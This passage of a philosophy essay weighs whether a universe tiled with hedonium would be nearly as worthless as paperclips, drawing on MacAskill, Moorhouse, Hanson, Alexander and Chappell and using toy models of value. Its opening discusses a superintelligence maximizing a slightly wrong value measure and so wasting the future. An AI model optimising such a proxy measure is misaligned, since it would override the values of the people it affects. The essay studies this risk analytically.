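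The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart". Let *U* be the true measure of how good an outcome is, and let *V* be a slightly wrong one. Among familiar outcomes, *U* and *V* rise and fall together. A superintelligence that maximizes *V* searches a far larger range of outcomes, where the two may no longer be related. If they are completely unrelated there, we should expect the outcome with the highest *V* to have about the average *U* of all possible arrangements of matter, nearly all of which are worthless. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it doesn't explain when and why *U* and *V* stop being related.

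The argument isn't specific to AI. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then the lines split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. In ordinary life, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander writes that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism implies that "we should tile the universe with rats on heroin", while religious morality implies that everyone should sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

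Some of Carlsmith's friends approve of repeating the best experience for ever, or of perfect experiences that have no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, a future built on their values would be as worthless as one full of paperclips. After enough reflection, hedonists might settle on slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, which Carlsmith calls "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2". Each group might likewise regard the other's universe as a waste.

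The hedonist can make the same complaint about the critic. Suppose hedonium produces 1,000 times as much pleasure per unit of energy as a varied civilisation. If hedonium is the best feasible future, with a value of 1, a hedonist gives the varied civilisation a value of 0.001. To the hedonist, the critic who wants love, knowledge and novelty in every galaxy is then nearly as bad as a paperclip maximizer.

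Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If any small difference in values ruins the future, nobody can trust anyone else with it, or even their own future self, because a book or a bout of indigestion might change their values slightly. He doesn't believe this or attribute it to Yudkowsky. One way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that most people would come to agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He suspects that many people, given control of the universe, would create something far better than paperclips. If so, small differences in values often don't ruin the future, and we should be less sure that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin it.

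He also suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with unlimited power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because nobody can impose theirs on everyone else. But a balance of power isn't enough by itself. A universe divided between staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers would be more varied than one full of paperclips, but hardly better.

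Hanson makes a related complaint, which Carlsmith reconstructs in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* On this account, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have values that lead to a worthless future. Hanson rejects both expectations and attributes the extra fear to favouritism towards one's own group. He thinks AIs will resemble us more than Yudkowsky expects, and that our human descendants may come to differ from us just as much as AIs would. His response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book poses this challenge in its title, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025).

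One possible answer is that people should control their descendants' values too. Hanson (2012), in a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, called this "value totalitarianism". He thought it deserved consideration, but said people are rightly wary of the global control it would require. Someone replied to object to the word "descendant", since one could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our child.

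Hanson would let our descendants change their values as they like. They might come to want nothing but bliss, and on his view the fact that people today would hate the result is not much of an objection. Anyone who objects needs a standard that applies even to people who don't share it.

### The classical utilitarian's answer

A classical utilitarian can accept almost everything Yudkowsky says about human psychology and the behaviour of maximizers. His examples show that people would dislike hedonium, but unless human values are the right standard, which the utilitarian denies, they don't show that it is bad.

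Yudkowsky defends the premise by arguing that people who want to move beyond human morality still need some idea of what would count as an improvement, and that this idea exists only in their own brains. Even those who say they would be happy to let the future go its own way wouldn't accept a universe full of paperclips. He thinks they do have a standard but have stopped noticing that it is a human one.

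This argument works well against someone who claims to have no preferences about the future. A hedonist makes no such claim, and has a standard that already rules out paperclips. That standard is in human brains, but so are Yudkowsky's standard and our knowledge of arithmetic, so its being there doesn't tell us whether it is correct.

"Human values" is also ambiguous. If it covers anything that humans value, it includes hedonism, so the premise can't rule hedonism out. If it means what most people would endorse after careful reflection, the verdict on hedonium depends partly on evidence about what people choose. A hedonist could accept that evidence and say that most people are wrong, but would then have to argue that pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks of it, and that nothing else is.

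## Happiness machines in a model of the future's value

Hedonists and their critics can each accuse the other of wasting the universe. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill take neither side in *No Easy Eutopia*, their August 2025 essay for Forethought. They imagine a future in which humanity survives, grows enormously rich and gives people most of what they want, but nobody tries especially hard to bring about the best possible outcome. They argue that, on most moral views, this civilisation would probably miss most of the value it could have achieved, perhaps without anyone noticing. This could happen if, for example, it acted on the wrong theory of well-being.

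### The same mistake in two directions

Their example is a future full of "happiness machines", which live in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. On an objective list view, this future might lose "almost everything of value". They also imagine a civilisation whose members strive, achieve, understand things, appreciate beauty and care about one another. If conscious experience is all that matters, that civilisation might involve "a tremendous waste of resources" that could have supported happiness machines.

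Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which theory is right. They think there is often no future that turns out well on every reasonable view. In their example, each side's charge of waste follows from its own theory of well-being, so the charge can't be a reason to prefer that theory.

The hedonist's accusation depends partly on how efficiently happiness machines can produce pleasure. If they produced only twice as much pleasure per unit of energy as happy people do, the rich civilisation would still achieve half of what was possible. The list theorist's accusation depends on how goods combine, which no discovery about machines would settle.

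Someone who can't decide between the theories might average the values each future has under them. If they were equally confident in both theories, the happiness machines would score roughly (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, and so would the rich civilisation. But this assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on both theories, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that kind of assumption arbitrary.

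### Multiplying the factors

To explain how one mistake could cost so much, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In their toy model, each of *N* factors gets a random score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely, and the factors are independent, so a high score on one says nothing about the others. The value of the future is

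V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N.

Each factor scores 1/2 on average, so the mean value of the future is 2^−N. Adding a factor halves this mean value, even though the average score per factor stays the same.

With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and 99.9% are worth less than 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future in this model. Elsewhere in the essay they set that standard at the 99.99th percentile, which here would be about 0.64. The share of futures at least half as good as the best feasible one is 1.5% by the first standard and 0.6% by the second.

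A single low score can ruin a future that does well in every other way. In MacAskill's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Now suppose that a hedonium universe scores 1 for happiness and 0.1 on each of four other factors, say knowledge, friendship, autonomy and diversity. The product is 1 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The average is 1.4/5, or 0.28. Hedonium might deserve even lower scores on the other factors, and the product is very sensitive to how low they are:

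| Future | Happiness | Each of the other four | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.28 |
| Hedonium | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 0.208 |
| Hedonium | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedonium is exactly as bad as paperclips only if we multiply the scores and at least one of them is 0. If the scores are low but above 0, multiplying them still implies that nearly all the value is lost. If we average them, hedonium keeps at least a fifth of the maximum value, whatever else it lacks.

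In the five-factor model, roughly 95% of random futures beat the hedonium in the table's first row, whether we multiply or average the factors. But its value relative to the best feasible future, taken here as the 99.9th percentile, depends heavily on which rule we use. Suppose we could trade guaranteed hedonium for a gamble between that best future and extinction. The trade would be worth making if the chance of the best future were above about 1 in 4,800 when we multiply, or about 1 in 3 when we average.

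### What would justify multiplying

Multiplying factors obviously makes sense when they are dimensions of a single quantity, as length and width are of area. A classical utilitarian multiplies the number of minds by their average well-being, so the total value is zero if the minds feel nothing, however many there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite total utilitarianism as a view with this structure. But happiness and friendship aren't obviously dimensions of one quantity, so a critic of hedonium needs another reason to multiply them.

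A more promising reason is that goods enhance one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could one with a great diversity of happy engineered drones. Because the model multiplies the scores, the value of improving one depends on all the others. Raising happiness from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to a future that scores 1 on the other four factors, but only 0.00005, or 10,000 times less, to a future that scores 0.1 on each of them. Joy is plausibly worth more among friends, or when it comes from a real achievement, but it is much less plausible that it is worth 10,000 times more.

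Moorhouse and MacAskill also draw comparisons with personal wealth, which seems to follow roughly the pattern we would expect if it were the product of many contributing causes, and with individual well-being. Someone whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression may be much closer to average well-being than to that of the luckiest people.

Wealth is a weak analogy because the model concerns the parts of a future's value, whereas the factors behind wealth are only its causes. Depression is a closer analogy, but an average life isn't close to worthless, so the case supports something milder than the model. It also doesn't help a critic of hedonium, who needs to show that happiness is worth little without other goods. The depressed person may have friends, money and achievements but lacks happiness, which suggests that other goods are worth little without happiness, as hedonists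 already believe.

Even if a future that lacks any one good is worthless, it doesn't follow that a future with low scores is nearly worthless. Suppose we take the fifth root of the product. A future with a score of 0 still gets 0, but hedonium gets 0.16 instead of 0.0001. Both rules rank all futures in the same order, so we can't choose between them by asking which of two futures is better. They differ only about gambles. Someone who used the fifth root would keep the hedonium unless the alternative offered at least about a 16% chance of the best future.

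### Negative futures and hundreds of factors

Published criticism has concentrated on other parts of the model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the series that includes the essay, calls it "a major mistake" to let the factors run only from 0 to 1. Humanity could create futures worse than extinction, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or by denying moral consideration to digital minds. The model can't represent such futures, and allowing negative scores wouldn't fix it, because two negative factors have a positive product.

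MacAskill says the series is mainly about making good futures better and isn't meant to discourage work on preventing astronomical suffering. The omission doesn't affect comparing hedonium with paperclips, since neither universe contains suffering. It matters more when comparing hedonium with a free and varied civilisation, which might contain a lot of it.

The review also observes that a future with hundreds of factors could have an expected value 10^20 times lower than a near-best one, though 67 factors are enough for that in the toy model. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, saw this as a problem for anyone who wants to improve the future, because people who fix some factors will still get many others wrong and lose nearly all the value. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors but thought it might not be with five. He added that people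 could try to improve all the factors together.

That reply drops the assumption that the factors are independent. At the opposite extreme, where all five factors always have the same score *x*, the mean of *x*⁵ is 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times the mean with independent factors. A civilisation wise enough to get friendship and knowledge right might well get happiness right too. Correlation between the factors makes good futures more likely, but it doesn't raise the value of hedonium, whose scores are extremely uneven.

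Another commenter asked whether the scale should go higher than the 99.99th percentile, since on an extreme view most of the possible value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures. Classical utilitarianism could be such a view. If the chance that anyone fills the universe with hedonium is less than 1 in 10,000, a classical utilitarian has to value that future at more than 1, and perhaps much more.

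### Why a linear pluralist tiles too

The toy model counts diversity as a factor, and hedonium does badly on it. But someone who cares about friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure may also want to fill the universe with copies of one thing. On any linear view, each parcel of resources adds its value independently, so the total value of *M* similar parcels is

V = v(a₁) + v(a₂) + … + v(a_M),

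where a₁ is the way a civilisation arranges the first parcel and v(a₁) is the value of that arrangement. As with classical utilitarianism, the best plan is to repeat the best arrangement, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "value-efficient", in every parcel. The only exception is an exact tie between two arrangements, which they think unlikely.

The argument does not require *v* to measure pleasure. A pluralist could use the five-factor product for *v*, so that a parcel with bliss but no friendship would be worth very little. The pluralist would then look for the best possible society and copy it, with its friendships and discoveries, in every galaxy. The copies would all be the same, even if each society was diverse.

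A varied universe would lose little value if many arrangements were nearly as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is unlikely, because they expect value per unit of resources to be "fat-tailed", meaning that a few uses are far better than the rest. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what civilisations could do with galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves suspect Russell of hyperbole, and the survey measured remembered intensity, not value per unit of energy. They add that anyone who is unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should still treat it as fat-tailed when calculating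 expected value.

Even a classical utilitarian might have reasons not to fill the universe with hedonium. MacAskill mentions that they could instead try to create infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with beings simulating our universe. The utilitarian would try the most promising options first, so additional resources would achieve less and less. He thinks people in such a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual.

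The problem also arises for nonlinear views. MacAskill calls it the "Monoculture Problem" in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which presents an idea he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares a world of very different people who all lead excellent lives with a world of identical copies of the best-off person among them. Most people would probably prefer the varied world, but two widely accepted principles imply that the world of copies is better.

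Suppose the varied world contains three people with well-being of 8, 9 and 10. If everyone were raised to 10 but stayed as different as before, two people would gain and nobody would lose, so by the Pareto principle the world would be better. By the principle of anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of well-being. Three copies of the best-off person are therefore as good as three different people at 10, and so better than the original three. The copies are also better on views that rank worlds by average well-being, and egalitarians have no reason to object, since the copies are equal.

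The argument makes no assumption about what well-being consists of, so rejecting hedonism isn't enough to answer it. Critics who object to hedonium because it is the same everywhere have to reject one of these principles.

Richer theories of well-being can change what a civilisation would copy. One reader, commenting on MacAskill's replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, supposed that friendship contributes to well-being and that befriending one's own clone is worth less than befriending someone else. The ideal unit to copy would then have to be a community, or even an improved Earth. The reader didn't find a universe full of such Earths obviously worse than a more varied one. People who share that reaction may dislike hedonium mainly because each copy contains so little, rather than because there are so many copies.

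### Ceilings on value

A view is bounded if no world can be better than some fixed limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that bounded views often don't remove the need for tiling. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, a curve is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice. A varied civilisation could come close to the limit without using every galaxy in the best way only if the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes and is fairly low.

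A low limit on a future's value means that people don't have to tile the universe, but it doesn't count against hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or nearby. Suppose that this utopia provides one unit of good and that hedonium around a single star provides a millionth of a unit. Suppose also that a future with *g* units is worth g/(1 + g), which is always less than 1. The utopia is then worth 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of stars within reach at 10²², so hedonium around all of them would provide 10¹⁶ units and be worth almost exactly 1.

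Hedonium has a further advantage if goods and bads have separate limits of the same size. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars would then fall below half of the best possible value if it used even one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. It is hard to imagine a free and varied civilisation with so little suffering, whereas hedonium contains none if it works as intended.

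A limit on total value also doesn't make variety better in itself. One commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposed multiplying people's average well-being by a function that levels off as the population grows, an idea that MacAskill traced to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. On this view, value depends only on how many people there are and how well off they are, so identical copies of the best-off person would still be best. Only a limit on the value that pleasure alone can contribute would make hedonium inadequate.

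### Valuing variety across the whole

Forethought's Saturation View separately limits how much each kind of experience can count toward a world's value. MacAskill imagines all possible kinds on a map, with similar ones close together. Each experience lights up its own place on the map and a small area around it, but each place can get only so bright. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

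His simplified version has a grid of nine cells. An intense experience spreads its well-being equally over its own cell and the neighbouring cells. A cell that receives an amount *x* contributes x/(x + 1) to the world's value, which approaches 1 as *x* grows. Copies of one experience on the edge of the grid can reach six cells, so their total value always stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9. Suppose a world contains 60 units of well-being, all from copies of one such experience. Each of the six cells receives 10 units, and the world is worth 6 × 10/11, or about 5.45. With ten times as many copies, its value rises only to about 5.94.

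The grid makes repetition look better than it does in the full theory. In that theory, MacAskill expects that getting close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so hedonium would achieve only a minute fraction of the possible value. Changing the colour of an object in the background wouldn't bring it much closer, since almost identical experiences count as much the same. Hedonium would still be better than paperclips. MacAskill stresses that identical copies are not worthless: "Two bliss-clones is a lot better than one!"

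In MacAskill's preferred version, only experiences have value, so a hedonist about well-being can accept the Saturation View and reject hedonium. A linear pluralist can reject hedonism and still favor filling the universe with copies of the same thing.

MacAskill suggests that people who simply prefer the uniform world imagine an extremely long life. He thinks few of them would spend it repeating their best moment, even if they could never get bored. Utilitarians usually hold that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, so he asks why they should want for the universe what they wouldn't want for themselves. They could answer that the preference for variety within a life is a mistake.

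The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that adding variety to the uniform world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out valuing art or the natural environment for their own sake, though a hedonist would gladly accept that. *The Reified Referent*, another critical response, argues that variety could be useful for purposes such as exploration. It also warns that valuing variety may lead to a wider range of good and bad feelings, which is a danger for anyone who cares most about reducing suffering.

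The view has strange consequences. The value of making hedonium here could depend on whether aliens have already made the same kind elsewhere. If the badness of suffering has a ceiling too, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding a vast amount of similar suffering along with one barely happy life could count as an improvement. MacAskill considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

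Critics of hedonium may also find that the future they prefer does badly on the Saturation View. MacAskill points out that even a joyful and highly diverse civilisation might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its members led lives that grew out of human ones. Most possible kinds of experience might be ones that only aliens or AIs could have. A galaxy of human friendships, discoveries and art would include more kinds of experience than hedonium would, but both might leave out nearly all of them.

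## A pleasant moment run on a loop

People who like the idea of making as many copies as possible of the best arrangement of matter often imagine vast numbers of happy people, perhaps in simulated worlds, who make friends, learn skills and create art. A critic within the effective altruism movement has argued that hedonists can't assume this outcome. Pleasure and happy lives go together today, but a civilisation that could design minds from scratch might need fewer resources to produce the pleasure without the lives.

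### Pleasure without a life around it

In the critic's main example, a computer simulates the mind of someone about to propose marriage. It simulates the experience of hearing "yes", then runs the same moment again from the start. Simulating the whole relationship would take far longer. If the courtship lasts three years, the happy moment lasts a minute and every simulated minute takes the same amount of computation, the computer could run the moment about 1.6 million times with the computation needed for one courtship.

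A person inside the loop wouldn't notice anything wrong, because each run starts from the same mental state and they can't remember earlier runs or grow tired of them. But their joy depends on apparent memories of a relationship that never happened, so the loop is deceptive in the same way as a pill that gives people joy about discoveries they never made.

The critic's other creature, an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, presumably has no beliefs about its past that could be false. The critic would still prefer one mildly satisfied Socrates to an astronomical number of blissful butterflies.

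Company might also take too much computation. In the online game *World of Warcraft*, a hundred players who are far apart need only a hundred connections to the server. If they gather in one place, the server also has to relay actions between 4,950 pairs of players. Simulated people who met would also have to form mental models of one another, and people are harder to model than trees and rocks. Suppose an isolated mind takes one unit of computation, and each companion it has to model adds 0.05. In a group of 21, every mind takes 1 + 20 × 0.05, or 2 units, so a hedonist should prefer a larger number of isolated minds unless company at least doubles everyone's pleasure.

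All this is guesswork about engineering. Perhaps a being can feel pleasure only if it makes plans, revises its beliefs and is aware of itself as lasting through time, in which case even the most efficient way to produce pleasure would involve something like a life. The critic thinks that would be a remarkable coincidence, since evolution didn't select for efficiency in producing pleasure.

### Whether pleasure is a proxy

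The critic also argues that hedonists can't rescue their theory by showing that pleasure and happy lives will in fact stay together. Similarly, an economist might say that GDP is what fundamentally matters. If someone described a possible world in which GDP soars while people's lives get worse, the economist could reply that this would never happen. But if the economist agrees that it would be wrong to maximize GDP in such a world, then GDP, however reliable, is only a proxy for what fundamentally matters.

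By the same test, if hedonists would choose happy lives over a larger quantity of pleasure that isn't part of any life, then pleasure isn't what they fundamentally value, even if nobody ever has to make the choice.

A hedonist can pass the test by choosing the pleasure. The critic finds this absurd but doesn't refute it, so the GDP analogy persuades only people who already share the critic's reaction to the loop. The analogy does more to weaken the evidence for hedonism. Everything that has felt pleasure so far has been a living creature with a past and a future, so our experience that pleasure is good supports "happy lives are good" just as well as "pleasure is good". Someone who supports filling the universe with pleasure because they imagined a crowd of happy people doesn't yet have a reason to support filling it with butterflies.

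The argument also explains when and why a slightly wrong measure of value stops tracking the true one, an explanation Carlsmith found missing from the general case for fragile value. Pleasure tracks happy lives because only living things can feel it, and it stops tracking them once engineers can make something else that feels.

One compromise is that pleasure counts only when it occurs in something like a human life. The critic would accept this but doubts that anyone who did so could remain a hedonist, because the reason pleasure must occur in such a life would probably be something else that is good about lives. The condition might also exclude the pleasures of many animals.

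Replacing pleasure with satisfied desires doesn't help much either. A mind sophisticated enough to have desires might want to go on existing, which would make it wrong to reset it after each success. But its designers could leave that desire out. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a mind could be made to want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button once.

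The critic concludes that a universe optimised for pleasure would be nowhere near as good as one full of happy lives, which is the claim of lost value. None of the three examples shows that the butterfly's pleasure is worthless.

### Why ordinary cases don't settle extreme ones

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, gives a more general account of why theories that agree about charity and theft disagree about hedonium. He starts from the statistical fact that even when two traits are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one rarely has the most of the other. For example, the person with the strongest arm usually has a very good grip, but not the best.

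Happiness is similar. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from examples such as a happy millionaire with a loving family and an unhappy prisoner in chronic pain. She can't tell from the examples whether the word refers to life satisfaction or to pleasant feelings. She will still have an opinion about whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, and another child who learned from the same examples may have the opposite one.

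He thinks people learn morality the same way, from cases where every moral system agrees. This is the reasoning behind his image of train lines that share a route and then split.

An imperfect correlation between pleasure and meaning would not by itself make hedonium a disaster. If the correlation were 0.9 and both were normally distributed, an outcome five standard deviations above average for pleasure would on average be 4.5 above average for meaning. Someone who cared about meaning would have little to complain about. Alexander sees this problem, which is why he replaces the image of tails with one of trains. He writes that from a religious perspective, turning the universe into euphoric nervous tissue is "completely abominable" rather than second best. The objection to hedonium therefore works only if pleasure stops being correlated with other goods altogether, as it does in the loop.

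*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* denies that meaning and pleasure were ever closely correlated. It argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity, so people can gain meaning only by giving up the same amount of positive emotion. This seems too strong, because the prisoner in chronic pain probably has little of either. But if meaning and pleasure compete even in ordinary lives, hedonists and their critics already disagree about how to live, and hedonium only makes the disagreement more visible.

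Alexander values several different things, so he expects to find any outcome that serves only one of them repugnant, whichever theory recommends it. He makes an exception for people who think morality consists of facts about the world rather than our conception of it, and says they should "just do the thing that's actually ethical".

This lets them off too easily. If there are moral facts, people still have to find out what they are, and they test moral theories mainly against the ordinary cases on which all the theories agree. Success in those cases gives hedonism no advantage over a rival that fits them equally well, and so little reason for confidence in applying it to whole galaxies, though a utilitarian who believes in objective morality can still say that the truth may well be repugnant. One of Alexander's readers concluded that people should stick to actions that at least a few moral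 systems approve of.

### Whether anyone benefits

The critic objects partly that the loop contains pleasure but nobody whose life it improves. Richard Yetter Chappell (2015), in *Value Receptacles*, distinguishes two forms of utilitarianism that differ on this point. A "utility fundamentalist" thinks pleasure is good in itself and people matter only because they are where pleasure occurs, while a "welfarist" thinks pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it.

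Chappell separates them with an imaginary case. Bob is in pain, and a utilitarian becomes convinced that the pain is good for him. A welfarist would then have no reason to relieve it for its own sake. A utility fundamentalist would still want to get rid of it, because she wants less pain in the universe whether or not that helps anyone. Chappell calls her attitude fetishistic and describes helping people as a side effect of her real goal, which is "patterning the universe with a particular class of experiences". That phrase also fairly describes tiling, although he wrote it about utilitarians responding to Bob's pain.

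Under welfarism, the loop is worthless only if a momentary experience benefits nobody. Chappell stays neutral between two views that would settle whether it does. On the first, each momentary self matters in its own right, so every run of the loop benefits someone, and a hedonium universe contains more beneficiaries than any civilisation could. On the second, only a person's welfare over their whole existence matters, and their good moments matter as parts of it. A moment of bliss that belongs to no lasting person would then be good for no one, and a welfarist could hold that the loop has no value without giving up hedonism.

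That second route is less secure than it looks, because anyone who takes it has to say how long a subject must last, and how connected its moments must be, before pleasure can be good for it. If the subject must last a day and have some memory of the morning, a maximizer would fill the universe with whatever creatures meet that standard using the fewest resources.

Welfarism also explains why we should help Bob much better than it explains why we should create anyone at all. Chappell notes that we can't want a merely possible person to exist for that person's sake, since there is no such person yet, but only "for the sake of the world, perhaps". When a civilisation decides whether to make hedonium, every piece of it is a merely possible being, but so is every happy human child who might be born in a distant galaxy.

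Chappell's main concern is a second way of treating people as receptacles. He imagines a utilitarian with two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. If she feels as indifferent as she would between a $20 bill and two tens, she is treating them as interchangeable means to a total. She ought to feel torn, because each person's welfare is a separate good. Chappell (2018) reports in *Constitutive Instrumentality* that the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks nobody holds the view Chappell criticizes. Total well-being is everyone's well-being taken together, so Lazar doesn't see how anyone could value the total for its own sake and the individuals only as a means to it.

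Whoever is right, the same future is best. A utilitarian who values each person separately may regret, for every person's sake, converting humanity into hedonium, and still conclude that it is the right thing to do.

Chappell's proposal about death may even favour hedonium. He suggests that utilitarians can count death as bad in itself when it cuts short important plans and projects. That makes converting existing people into hedonium worse, but the harm of thwarting a few billion lives is small compared with the pleasure of billions of galaxies. The proposal also makes it riskier to create minds with plans. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead to the constant deletion and replacement of digital minds, and if death is bad in itself, each deletion adds to the harm. Deleting a butterfly's mind would not add this harm, because a butterfly has no projects to interrupt.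 To avoid favouring hedonium, a utilitarian would have to count carrying out a plan as a good in addition to the pleasure it brings.

### Rich pleasures and the best size for a mind

Hedonists can object that the butterfly is a caricature. One utilitarian who found the critic's argument unusually compelling replied that value depends on the quality of mental states, and that the best ones are probably rich experiences rather than simple pleasures. This utilitarian expects a mind's capacity for pleasure to grow faster than the computation it uses, and so imagines connected minds that keep growing instead of isolated minds stuck on one sensation.

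Shulman and Bostrom offer some support. They find it plausible that, even when maximally intense pleasure takes up a mind's whole attention, a larger and "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of it, much as a large happy population contains more happiness than a small one.

A simple model shows what follows. Suppose a mind that uses *c* units of computation for its experience feels an amount of pleasure *c^a*, and that every mind also needs a fixed overhead of *f* units just to exist. With *C* units in total, a civilisation can run *C*/(*c* + *f*) minds of this size, and their total pleasure is

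*C* × *c^a* / (*c* + *f*).

When *a* is less than 1, doubling a mind's computation less than doubles its pleasure. Very small minds waste most of their resources on overhead, while very large ones suffer from diminishing returns. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*(*c* + *f*) = *c*, so the best size is

*c* = *af* / (1 − *a*).

If the overhead is 100 units and the civilisation has a million units to spend, the best plan depends on *a* as follows:

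| Exponent *a* | Best size *c* | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 1 or more | 999,900 | 1 |

The butterfly corresponds to a low exponent or a small overhead. When *a* is less than 1 and there is no overhead, the best mind is the smallest one that can feel anything. When *a* is exactly 1, merging minds only saves overhead. When *a* is greater than 1, larger minds always produce more pleasure from the same resources. With an exponent of 1.2 and no overhead, a thousand separate minds would feel about a quarter as much pleasure as a single mind made from the same resources.

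Nobody knows the exponent. *On Moral Scaling Laws*, an essay that assumes hedonism, sketches arguments for several answers without endorsing any. If feelings come from many small parts of a brain acting independently, as a crowd's happiness comes from its members, then *a* is 1. If they come from interactions between different kinds of parts, *a* could be 2 or more, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the brain does. But many of those interactions might never affect anything in a very large brain, which would lower the exponent. The essay also includes an argument for exponential growth. A brain missing a small piece would presumably still feel, so an intact brain might contain a vast number of overlapping minds, each of which counts.

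A high exponent would not give the utilitarian the future described in the reply. It favours merging connected minds into one, which would rule out friendship between them. It also does not guarantee intense happiness. *On Moral Scaling Laws* concludes that, if moral worth grows faster than size, the best plan is probably to build one enormous mind from nearly all accessible matter and keep it slightly pleased for a while, even if smaller, galaxy-sized brains could be much happier.

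### Rich experiences can be copies too

The model determines how large each mind should be, but not whether the minds should differ. If the best size is 900 units, some experience available to a mind of that size is better than the others, and on a linear view the civilisation should run it in all 1,000 minds. The experience might be an afternoon of music and conversation, richer than anything a human has felt, and it would be identical in every mind.

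With an exponent above 1, there might be only one mind and therefore nothing to copy. But a single mind is physically unlikely, because a signal takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the expansion of the universe will eventually prevent distant galaxies from exchanging signals at all. A civilisation would probably have to build one very large mind per region instead, and those minds could all be copies. Even a single mind could spend its whole existence repeating its best experience.

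Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could largely do without boredom and tolerance, which might otherwise stop them from repeating one pleasant moment. By contrast, one human meditator who learned to enter states of intense physical pleasure reports wanting to do something less pleasant after about ten minutes, although the pleasure was as intense as before. This is a problem for the view that people want only pleasure. A hedonist could count the life of a mind stuck on one pleasure as extraordinarily good, while an objective list theorist who thinks the best lives balance several goods might rate it below an ordinary human life.

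Richness therefore answers the complaint that each piece of hedonium contains too little, but not the complaint about uniformity. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill illustrates the second complaint by imagining a moment of love or insight so wonderful that people today would give up years of happy life for it. This moment never happens, because a civilisation finds another that is very slightly better and takes the same resources, and repeats that one almost endlessly. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. He compares the repeated moments to replicas of Michelangelo's *David*. A replica has some value, but less than the original, and each further replica adds less.

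A hedonist can answer that the replica adds less because visitors who have already seen the original get less from it, whereas each run of the loop feels as good as the first.

*On Moral Scaling Laws* mentions a much harsher view of copies, on which identical experiences add nothing to one another. A universe of identical loops would then be worth only as much as one run of one loop, which is practically nothing on a cosmic scale. A hedonist who accepted this could agree with the critics that hedonium is hardly better than paperclips. The natural objection is that nobody would think an experience they had just enjoyed was less good because a stranger had felt exactly the same last week. Defenders answer that each experience is still as good as it feels, and that their claim is about the total value of a world. A worse problem arises if the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere.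 Every experience then happens somewhere else anyway, so nothing anyone does here adds any value, whether they make hedonium, paperclips or a happy civilisation.

### Many mediocre pleasures

The mind-size model leaves out the work of improving an experience. Philip Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers self-replicating robots that spread through space and turn each planet into hedonium. He argues that if each further improvement takes more work than the last, the robots would produce more total welfare by making mediocre experiences and moving on than by fully optimising each planet.

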